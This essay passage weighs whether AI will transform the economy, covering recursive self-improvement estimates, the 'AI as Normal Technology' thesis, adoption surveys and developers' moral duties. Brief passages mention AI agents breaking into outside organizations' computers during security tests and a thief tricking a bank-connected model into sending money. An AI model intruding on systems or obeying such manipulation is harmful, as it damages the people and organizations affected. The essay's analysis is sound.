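The same thing happens across an economy. When machines make a product cheaply, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and slow-growing sectors take up more of the total. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the examples of televisions and food, which became cheap while health care and education became relatively expensive. It also cites historical research which found that uneven innovation has slowed American productivity growth. Aghion and colleagues show that an economy can automate a constant fraction of its remaining tasks every year, approach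 full automation, and still grow at a steady rate.

The bottleneck argument fails if AI can do every essential task, or if automation keeps removing bottlenecks quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite the bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues also concede that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

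Even economists who stress bottlenecks allow for large changes. Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted a model of weak links to past growth and found that automation accounts for around half of it, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, which would double output in under six years. A blogger who heard Jones speak expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come earlier (Bayesian Investor 2026). According to Conversable Economist (2026), Jones himself expects only a modest addition to growth over the next decade or two, even if AI's abilities keep improving very rapidly.

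Yet Jones, a leading advocate of the bottleneck argument, also writes that AI "will likely be the most important technology we have ever developed," which is very close to the developers' claim. He disagrees with the more excited forecasts about how soon the gains will come. A developer who cites him to support the claim that AI will be unequalled in power should also accept his timetable or explain what is wrong with it.

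### How much AI research AI already does

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported in August 2026 that leading developers believed machines had begun to accelerate their own evolution. But Cunningham and colleagues note that almost every technology has contributed to its own improvement, so it is not remarkable in itself that AI does too. They ask whether AI could reach self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

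Anthropic has published the most direct measure of AI's contribution. It says that the share of its research and development that Claude, its AI model, "leads" rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. "Leads" means that Claude completes the work by itself with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post that it used its own models to make the ratings. The share also doesn't measure how much sooner the next model arrives because of Claude's work. If Claude took over the quarter of the work that people already did fastest, the schedule might barely change.

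OpenAI made a comparable claim that month in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which says the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can still be useful, but it is far from running a research program on its own.

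OpenAI's researchers clearly think the help is worth paying for. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed to a chart in an OpenAI report of AI use by the company's median researcher. The daily cost rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The spending doesn't show how much AI helps, however, because a company that wants to automate its research has reason to spend heavily before it knows how much it gets back.

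Comparisons between AI models and people have had mixed results. Anthropic tested whether its models or its researchers made better decisions about the next step in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. AI models did less well at actual optimization work. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each for computing. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 percent of extra speed, and that they spent most of those hours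 on ideas that failed.

Anthropic has also run into the bottleneck that Jones describes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of the code, human review became the constraint. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and it has the same logic as the harmonic mean. The company could let AI do the reviewing too, but it would lose a human check on the AI's code.

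### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and acceleration requires the product to be more than 1:

- the return to research effort, for which they use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year;
- the extra research effort that comes from a more capable model, which nobody has measured well;
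- the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms, for which they use 6.5.

This estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, to measure capability. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made research at least 15 percent more productive.

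The actual gain seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI in engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold.

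The gap between the estimated gain and the threshold is less certain than it looks, for two reasons. The gain could have averaged 9 percent while rising from 3 percent for the first eight points to 15 percent for the last eight, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. The threshold also depends on r, the return to research. If r were 1.2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 13 percent, and at 1.9 it would fall to about 8 percent, which is below the estimated gain. These are Ho and Whitfill's central values for r, and using them here is rough because Ho and Whitfill count only researchers as effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing power. Still, r is uncertain, and a plausible change in it could change the conclusion.

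Chan and colleagues reach the same verdict in their September 2026 paper, writing that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not a second, independent finding. But Chan's coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so people both inside and outside the AI companies take the possibility seriously.

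A shortage of computing power could still slow the loop. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out an explosion through software alone if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow. It is unclear whether they do. Small experiments use little computing power and sometimes predict what will work in large models, but some improvements make little difference until a developer has enough computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of research that suit it and then stalls on the rest. For example, software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient.

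*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that capabilities can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Large training runs can take three months or more. If developers cannot shorten them almost indefinitely, growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would not become infinite. Even without infinite growth, years of progress in a few months would be enough to overwhelm most governments.

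Forecasters disagree about how soon this might happen. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median 20 percent chance that one measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029, while a group of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided. That is a different event, because a system could build its successor without speeding up progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, announced in the title of its November 2026 update that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026).

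Any acceleration may also be limited to some kinds of invention. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to come first in programming, mathematics and other work in which a computer can quickly check the answer. Better algorithms would not necessarily bring better drugs or batteries, so AI could improve itself rapidly while the rest of technology advanced much as before. Even so, AI could become far more dangerous well before it made people much richer. Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link is enough to break a chain. For example, a criminal with an AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering might be able to hack the financial system.

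## What AI has changed so far, and the case that it is an ordinary technology

If AI is as powerful as its developers say, its effects should eventually reach hospitals, farms and shops as well as the companies that build it. By early 2026, most executives had seen no effect from AI on their firms' productivity. One explanation comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, a professor and a doctoral student in computer science at Princeton, who had already argued that AI is an important but ordinary technology, and that such technologies take decades to change an economy. Thompson (2026) writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the fundamental question is whether AI is normal.

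### The normal-technology thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean minor. They reject the view of AI as something like a new species, which might become superintelligent and act on its own. Their thesis combines a description of AI today, a prediction about its future and advice on how to treat it, so a reader could accept the description and still doubt the prediction.

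The prediction depends on separating stages that people often treat as one. Narayanan, in his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates them with programming. Researchers invent a method, the large language model. Companies turn it into products such as AI code editors. A few people start using them to make simple apps. Much later, people adapt, perhaps by expecting software made just for them. A developer can train a new model in months, but the later stages require people to change how they work and often require new rules.

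In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a model's power comes from people using it, not from its capability, which is what it can do in a test. A model that reads X-rays better than any radiologist does not change medicine until hospitals buy it and doctors act on what it finds. Narayanan and Kapoor expect use in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind capability because institutions and regulators move slowly.

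Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, addresses readers who had accepted their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them. It suggests that these readers may have misunderstood the thesis, which is about how slowly the use of AI catches up with its capabilities. A single model, whether weak or brilliant, is therefore hardly evidence either way. The guide also discusses the worry that this view is "almost tautological". That is a real weakness, because if no new model can count against the view, there needs to be some other way to show it is wrong.

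The unreliability of AI agents is one obstacle to their use. A later paper they coauthored proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a ten-step job without error only about 60 percent of the time. If nobody can predict which jobs will fail, someone has to check them all.

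### Why electric motors took forty years

The best-known precedent for such a delay is electrification, as described by the economic historian Paul David. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to the History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Yet *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports that in 1900 only 3 percent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power. David (1989) wrote that people in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics". In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) used the comparison to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

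A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Most early buyers of electric motors kept this arrangement. One motor turned a section of shaft and drove a group of machines, so the owner saved some energy but could not move the machines. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Firms could then build lighter, single-storey factories and line up the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the others.

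David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the productivity gains from electricity to the 1920s. Electricity's share of factory power in the United States rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output grew more than 5 percent a year faster than inputs of labour and capital, compared with less than 1 percent in the three decades before. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a series of lucky inventions.

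Owners had waited because their old factories still worked and replacing them did not pay, and because electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914. David and Wright credit the labor market as well as the motor. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the same time, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Firms therefore had a strong reason to get more from each worker just as the motor made that possible.

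A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the factory owner who put an electric motor on the old drive shaft. But a company can reorganize office work without rebuilding its offices, and AI may help with the reorganizing, so a forecast of forty years looks too long. Crafts found a much shorter lag for computers. The parallel is also biased, because David chose a technology that eventually raised productivity. A technology that was never going to do so would have looked just as unimpressive in 1900, so small gains today are not evidence that large ones are coming.

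### What models can do and what firms do with them

Measured AI capability has risen very fast. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's January 2026 figures, that length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR estimated a length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR's tasks can't reliably measure lengths beyond 16 hours.

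AI has made a similar jump in mathematics. On the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the jump. Both tests use well-defined problems with checkable answers, and neither measures whether a model can handle a vague request from a customer. A model that failed at half of its assignments would also need a good deal of supervision, as an employee would.

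Firms' use of AI has grown more slowly. The US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In November 2025, 17.3 percent of firms used AI. By early October 2026, 24.6 percent did, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied based on the Census data. Larger firms use it more, and Willison calculated from the October release that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees did. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, the Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function.

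The survey doesn't measure how much a firm uses AI. A plumber who drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its fraud department around AI. So the fact that 27.6 percent of health care businesses use AI, more than the national average, doesn't necessarily contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about safety-critical fields. That figure would include a clinic that uses AI only to write letters. A supplement to the survey gives some idea of how extensively firms use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Census researchers report that 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and that only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of it.

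Other surveys give much higher figures because they ask different people, so survey data can be used to make AI adoption look either rapid or slow. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI at work in November 2025. A Goldman Sachs survey found that 86 percent of small businesses used AI, but it covered only owners who had been through the bank's training programme. Just 15 percent of those businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations, according to *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026).

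AI adoption has grown faster than the share of people who say their organization profits from it. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. Among respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said their company was scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Eighty percent of all respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent attributed any of their organization's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before.

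These are people's impressions, with no comparison group, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI. AI's contribution could also have grown a good deal while the share stayed at 37 percent, because a company where it rose from 0.1 percent of profit to 4 percent would answer yes in both years. But the share of companies that credit AI with at least 5 percent of profit and call its effect significant has also stayed flat, at about 6 percent, so any rapid growth has not yet pushed many more companies past that mark.

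Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Most of those three years came before capable agents were available, so the answers are better evidence about chatbots than about the newest systems.

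### Code written and software used

AI should show results first in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. With the full set of tools, including agents that work unattended, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases (finished versions that users can install).

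Demirer and colleagues also checked four large app marketplaces. New apps had multiplied in most of them, but in all four, people used new apps no more than before in the first three months after launch. The researchers could not tell whether the new apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet. They attribute the falling percentages to the human work that remains, such as reviewing code, which is the bottleneck Jones describes.

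The study is observational, and programmers may adopt a tool because a busy project is starting. The researchers matched developers on earlier activity and ran the same test on tools without AI, but they could not completely rule out this explanation. In a randomized trial from 2025, which Demirer and colleagues cite, AI tools made experienced developers 19 percent less productive. Their study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, and there may be a lot of it. In McKinsey's survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organization had decided against buying some software because it could build it with AI. Some of the missing output may therefore be software that the researchers couldn't see.

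Another method gives a far smaller effect. The summary of *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a program that detects AI-written functions in over 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and that this has raised quarterly code output by 3.6 percent. The two estimates need not conflict, because 180 percent is the effect on people who adopted every kind of tool and 3.6 percent is an average that includes people who used none.

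### Acemoglu's estimate, then and now

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu produced the best-known small estimate of what AI would do for the economy. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version, relies on a theorem by Charles Hulten. It implies that, for small changes, the gain in an economy's productivity is the share of its tasks that a technology affects, multiplied by the average saving in cost on those tasks:

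4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years

Each number on the left is the product of two others. Acemoglu took from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by economic value. He then assumed that using it would be profitable for 23 percent of these within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. He averaged the results of experiments on writing and customer support to estimate a saving of 27 percent of labour cost. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent.

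All of this evidence predates today's agents. The 23 percent figure looks especially dated because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one task. A general model can do many tasks without being rebuilt for each. Agents have probably increased the 20 percent figure too, since they can carry out long jobs that a chatbot could only advise on. It is harder to say how much they have changed the 27 percent figure.

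Demirer and colleagues' results give two possible answers. If developers worked the same hours as before, 180 percent more commits means the labour cost of each commit fell by 64 percent, but 30 percent more releases means the labour cost of each release fell by only 23 percent, slightly less than Acemoglu assumed. The table applies both savings to the whole economy, first with Acemoglu's share of tasks and then with a share of 20 percent. The 20 percent share assumes that AI could help with 40 percent of tasks and would be profitable for half of those.

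| Assumptions | Share of tasks | Saving in total cost | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| His share, saving per release | 4.6% | 12% | 0.6% |
| His share, saving per commit | 4.6% | 34% | 1.6% |
| Larger share, saving per release | 20% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Larger share, saving per commit | 20% | 34% | 6.9% |

Releases are a better guide than commits because customers can't use code until it is released. Judged by releases, better models have raised the estimate mainly by widening the range of tasks, and a gain of around 2.5 percent over ten years seems more plausible than 0.66 percent. Even the highest figure is about 0.7 percentage points a year, close to what Crafts found for electricity in 1899–1929 and for computers in 1974–90. Crafts also counted growth from added equipment, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out, so the comparison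 somewhat understates AI's effect.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over three years, twice Acemoglu's figure in less than a third of the time. Such expectations should be discounted. A year before McKinsey's latest survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce, but only 14 percent now report that it did.

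*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes the more basic objection that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects but its formula omits the most important channels, such as faster research. Even if AI did every task in the economy with no labour, the formula would give a gain of only about 53 percent, or about 4.4 percent a year for a decade. No choice of inputs could make it produce an intelligence explosion, so a low result is not evidence against one. The formula does give a reasonable estimate of what AI saves on existing work.

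### Whether slow adoption limits the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor's critics can accept nearly all of this and still think AI is extremely dangerous. A technology has to be widely used to raise living standards, but a single user can cause a disaster with it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons when it used two of them to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A developer is also the first user of every model it trains, and in 2026 AI agents broke into outside organizations' computers during developers' security tests.

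A made-up example shows how much adoption matters. Suppose each running copy of an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. With 10,000 copies, the yearly risk of at least one disaster is about 63 percent. With 100 copies, which a developer could easily run before releasing anything, it is still about 1 percent. Slow adoption greatly reduces the danger in this example, but a 1 percent yearly risk of disaster would be intolerable for a chemical plant.

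The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor say slow AI adoption also apply unevenly. A hospital needs approval, insurance and staff who trust the system, whereas a criminal needs none of these. Rapid self-improvement, if it happens, would require thorough adoption only in the AI research industry.

*AI as Normal Technology* discusses accidents, misuse and misalignment, and recommends resilience as the main protection against catastrophe. An attacker with a capable model still has to get into a real system, and the defenders can use AI too. This is a good argument for harms that society can survive and learn from, such as a fraud wave or a power cut, but it is much weaker for a first failure that is also the worst one. The paper's distinction between capability and power does suggest a useful precaution, which is for developers to limit what a capable model can access.

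### What would count as evidence by 2030

Productivity statistics will test the economic half of the thesis. Crafts's highest figure is the 1.86 percentage points a year that computers and telecommunications added to American growth in the late 1990s. If AI adds more than that before 2030, "normal" will be the wrong word. A contribution of a few tenths of a point would fit the thesis well. A contribution near zero would also fit, but it would fit the view that AI is overrated equally well.

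The Census figures could mislead on whether AI is an ordinary technology. At the past year's pace, about 60 percent of American firms would use AI by the end of 2030, but most of them might still be using it for advertisements and emails. Stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor would be if the typical firm using AI had rebuilt most of its operations around it and was earning more as a result, or if hospitals let AI make serious decisions without a doctor's review. They expect those changes to take decades. A repeat of the GitHub study in 2029 would support their view if it still found far more code but hardly any more use of the finished software, because models will almost certainly be much better by then.

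The danger from AI needs separate tests. A few years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence of safety, since even people who are very worried don't think one is likely in any given year. Near misses are more informative because they happen more often. If capable agents became common and serious computer break-ins grew rarer, the case for resilience would look strong. If AI research came to run mostly without people while the rest of the economy barely changed, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right that technologies spread slowly but wrong about how much protection that gives.

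## Why power over a dangerous technology might create a duty

A technology can do great harm long before it makes most people richer, so what developers owe the public doesn't depend on how quickly AI spreads. The argument for this duty relies on the moral premise that people must guard against grave risks they create for others if they can foresee and influence those risks. Few people would deny this, but philosophers have given very different reasons for it. Some of these reasons would apply to anyone able to help, and others only to the people who created the danger.

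### What it means to be responsible

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a story about a drunken sea captain to show the many different meanings of "responsible". Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells it. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of his ship, though he insisted that winter storms were responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, and a court held him legally responsible for the loss of life.

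Hart used the story to separate four senses of the word:

- Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position, such as a captain's duty to his passengers.
- Causal responsibility is having brought something about, which a storm can do as well as a person.
- Liability responsibility is having to pay for a harm or answer for it.
- Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand and control one's own behaviour, which the doctors thought the captain had.

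According to Johnson, a person is typically blameworthy if she could control what she did, did something she was not supposed to do, and thereby caused harm. A driver who has a heart attack, runs a stop sign and causes a crash may not be to blame for it. A company can be liable without being to blame, for example when a product is defective even though the company did everything possible to make it safe.

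Forward-looking responsibility, unlike blame, applies before anything has gone wrong. The captain had to look after his passengers from the moment they boarded, and he would still have neglected that duty if the ship had come home safely by luck. So the fact that a developer's models have not yet caused a catastrophe doesn't show that it has met its duty. A disaster wouldn't prove that the developer had failed either, because a captain can lose a ship despite taking care.

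An AI model can cause harm but probably can't have a duty to prevent it. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues argue that AI systems aren't moral agents because they cannot choose to act differently. They say companies can have moral duties because companies consist of people who can choose.

Several of these people and companies may each be a cause of the same event. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a developer trains a model, a bank connects it to customers' accounts, and a thief tricks it into sending him money. All three are causes by this test, so the developer can't escape responsibility merely by blaming the thief. The test doesn't settle how much each should have done to prevent the theft.

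### What "ensure safety" could demand

Many everyday responsibilities require achieving a result, not just trying to. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, writes that parents have to make sure their children get fed, and a captain has to bring the ship safely to its destination. A developer that promises to "ensure" safety seems to accept this kind of responsibility.

However, no captain can guarantee a safe crossing, so a duty of care is more plausible than a duty to succeed regardless of the effort, time or money required. A duty of care requires someone to do what a reasonable person would do in the same job.

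Reasonable care sometimes means not going ahead. A captain who checks every lifeboat and then sails into a hurricane has not been careful. He can't make the voyage safe, but he can refuse to sail. A developer's duty of care works the same way. The developer must take the precautions that are worth taking and then judge how much danger remains. If too much remains, it has to stop, even though it did nothing wrong up to that point.

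Whoever holds the duty must also be able to carry it out. Porter and colleagues give the example of an engineer whose employer tells her to deliver a product on time when this conflicts with her duty to make sure it is acceptably safe. A company that makes a team responsible for safety but fixes the launch date in advance puts that team in much the same position.

### Power, ability and dependence

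The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that responsibility grows with power. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), he observed that earlier ethics dealt mostly with people who lived near each other at the same time. Nobody held a person responsible for the distant effects of a well-meant and well-considered act, and nature seemed too vast for people to damage. Modern technology changed this because its effects spread across the planet, accumulate and may be irreversible. Jonas's main example was the biosphere, which he said people had become responsible for "because of our power over it".

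Jonas argued that people are responsible for whatever they have the power to affect, and that modern technology gives them power over the survival of future generations. He concluded that they must not use technology in ways that endanger that survival. He added that people with this much power have a duty to find out what their actions will do, and a duty to recognize their own ignorance, because their ability to act will always exceed their ability to predict. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) describes the rule he proposed for such cases, a "heuristic of fear" that gives disproportionate attention to the worst possible outcomes.

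The main objection is that Jonas doesn't show why humanity has to continue. Jonas (1980), in a reprint of *Technology and Responsibility*, concedes that sacrificing the future for the present is not illogical, and that the ultimate basis for forbidding it "can only be metaphysical". Someone who doesn't share his metaphysics may reply that people who are never born have no complaint. This objection matters less for AI, because a catastrophe would also kill people alive now. A bigger gap is that Jonas's "we" is humanity as a whole, so his argument needs a further premise to show that a single AI company has a duty.

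The ability to prevent harm is a simpler ground for such a duty. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. In his example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer added that it makes no moral difference how far away the victim is, or whether millions of other people could also help.

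Amartya Sen reached a similar conclusion in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) from an argument he credits to the Buddha. A mother has duties to her child, even if the child offers nothing in return, because she can do things for it that it can't do for itself. Sen concluded that someone with the power to reduce injustice has a strong reason to do so, whether or not they caused it.

If the ability to prevent harm is enough to create a duty, a developer must make its models safe because it is well placed to do so. The usual objection is that such a duty would never end. Ability is also a weak basis for the developers' argument, because it doesn't tie them to the dangers of their own product. On this view, if a developer's money would save more lives by paying for malaria treatment than by testing its models, the developer should spend it on malaria treatment.

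Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) gives a third reason for such a duty. Goodin started from duties that hardly anyone disputes, such as those of parents and doctors. He argued that these duties arise because children and patients are especially vulnerable to what parents and doctors do, not, as is usually thought, because parents and doctors take them on voluntarily. Similar vulnerability, he argued, creates similar duties elsewhere. The public can't inspect an AI model or decide how its developer trains it, so by Goodin's reasoning the developer has a special duty to the public.

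But dependence doesn't settle how much a person owes. A pedestrian's life depends on every driver who passes her, but the drivers owe her only careful driving. A company can also create dependence for its own benefit. If a developer persuades thousands of hospitals to rely on its model, it could then cite their reliance as a reason to keep running a model that it ought to switch off.

### Imposing a risk and profiting from it

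A man who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs her even if the gun doesn't go off and she never finds out, because he had no right to risk her life. This suggests that exposing people to danger can be wrong in itself. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has built a theory on this idea, in which everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others unless something overrides that right. If developing AI exposes people to a risk of catastrophe that they have not agreed to bear, the developer needs a justification and must at least reduce the risk.

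The obvious objection is that this right would forbid ordinary activities. Every car journey puts pedestrians at some risk, and no driver can ask all of them for permission. If everyone had to consent, a single person could stop all traffic. Hansson answers that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Pedestrians put up with other people's driving, and in return they can drive, take a bus or have food delivered.

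Contractualists, who judge an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle allowing it, disagree about how to apply that test to risk. Suppose a technology exposes each of the world's 8 billion people to an independent one-in-a-million chance of death. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues that we should weigh the risk each person faces beforehand. Each person's complaint is then tiny, and some convenience to that same person might outweigh it. Other contractualists reply that about 8,000 people will almost certainly die, and that each of them will have the most serious complaint possible, which no amount of convenience for everyone else could outweigh.

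Neither side can easily account for extinction. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies together, each person faces the same risk as before, and the expected number of deaths is still 8,000. Anyone who thinks this possibility is worse than 8,000 scattered deaths has to appeal to something beyond individual complaints, such as Jonas's concern for the survival of humanity.

Profit is the last of the five grounds. It seems unfair for the owners of a business to keep the gains while strangers bear the danger, as when a ferry company overloads its ships to sell more tickets. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. If fairness requires those who gain from an activity to bear its costs, a profitable developer should pay for safety and compensate anyone it harms. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention a related idea, that developers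 of advanced technologies may owe payment to the people they expose to widely spread risk.

But a developer would owe precautions even if it made no money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and a dangerous model would have been just as dangerous then. Profit is therefore a better guide to who should pay for precautions than to whether they should be required. A profitable company also has a harder time claiming it can't afford them.

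### A bystander, a virus laboratory and a drug maker

The five grounds are easier to compare in cases where only some of them apply. Three such cases are a passer-by who is the only person near a drowning child, a publicly funded laboratory that makes a dangerous virus to study it, and a company that sells a new drug.

The laboratory has real counterparts. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka revealed that they had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which mutations would make bird flu dangerous to people. The research was meant to help prevent a pandemic, but critics feared that such a virus could escape and start one.

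| Ground | Passer-by | Virus laboratory | Drug maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over future generations | No | Possibly, in a very severe pandemic | Rarely |
| Ability to prevent harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Others' dependence | Yes, the child has nobody else | Yes, the public can't check the seals | Yes, patients can't test the drug |
| Risk without consent | No | Yes | Mostly not, if patients know the side effects |
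| Profit from the risk | No | Little or none | Yes |

The passer-by must get wet to save the child, but hardly anyone thinks he has to risk his own life. He is free to leave once the child is safe. The laboratory's duty is stricter. It has to contain the virus for as long as the virus exists, and it may not make one that it can't contain. The drug maker's duty is different because its patients accept the risk in the hope of getting better. The company has to test the drug and tell them honestly what it finds. If it hides a side effect, the patients haven't really consented, and its position becomes more like the laboratory's.

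These cases differ in too many ways to show by themselves why the laboratory's duty is stricter. Suppose instead that the laboratory needs a $5 million air filter, and a rich neighbour could buy it just as easily. The filter would save the same number of lives whoever paid. If nobody buys it, the laboratory has to stop its work. The neighbour would be generous to pay, and perhaps ought to, but he doesn't have to give up his own job if he refuses. Ability and cost are the same for both, so the laboratory's duty must be stricter because it creates the danger.

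Porter and colleagues similarly describe the ordinary view as holding that people have a duty not to harm others without justification, but a duty to help them only in some circumstances. A strict follower of Singer might deny that the laboratory and the neighbour differ, since the deaths are equally bad either way. But even he would have a practical reason to treat them differently, because laboratories would have less reason to avoid dangerous work if rich neighbours always paid for the filters.

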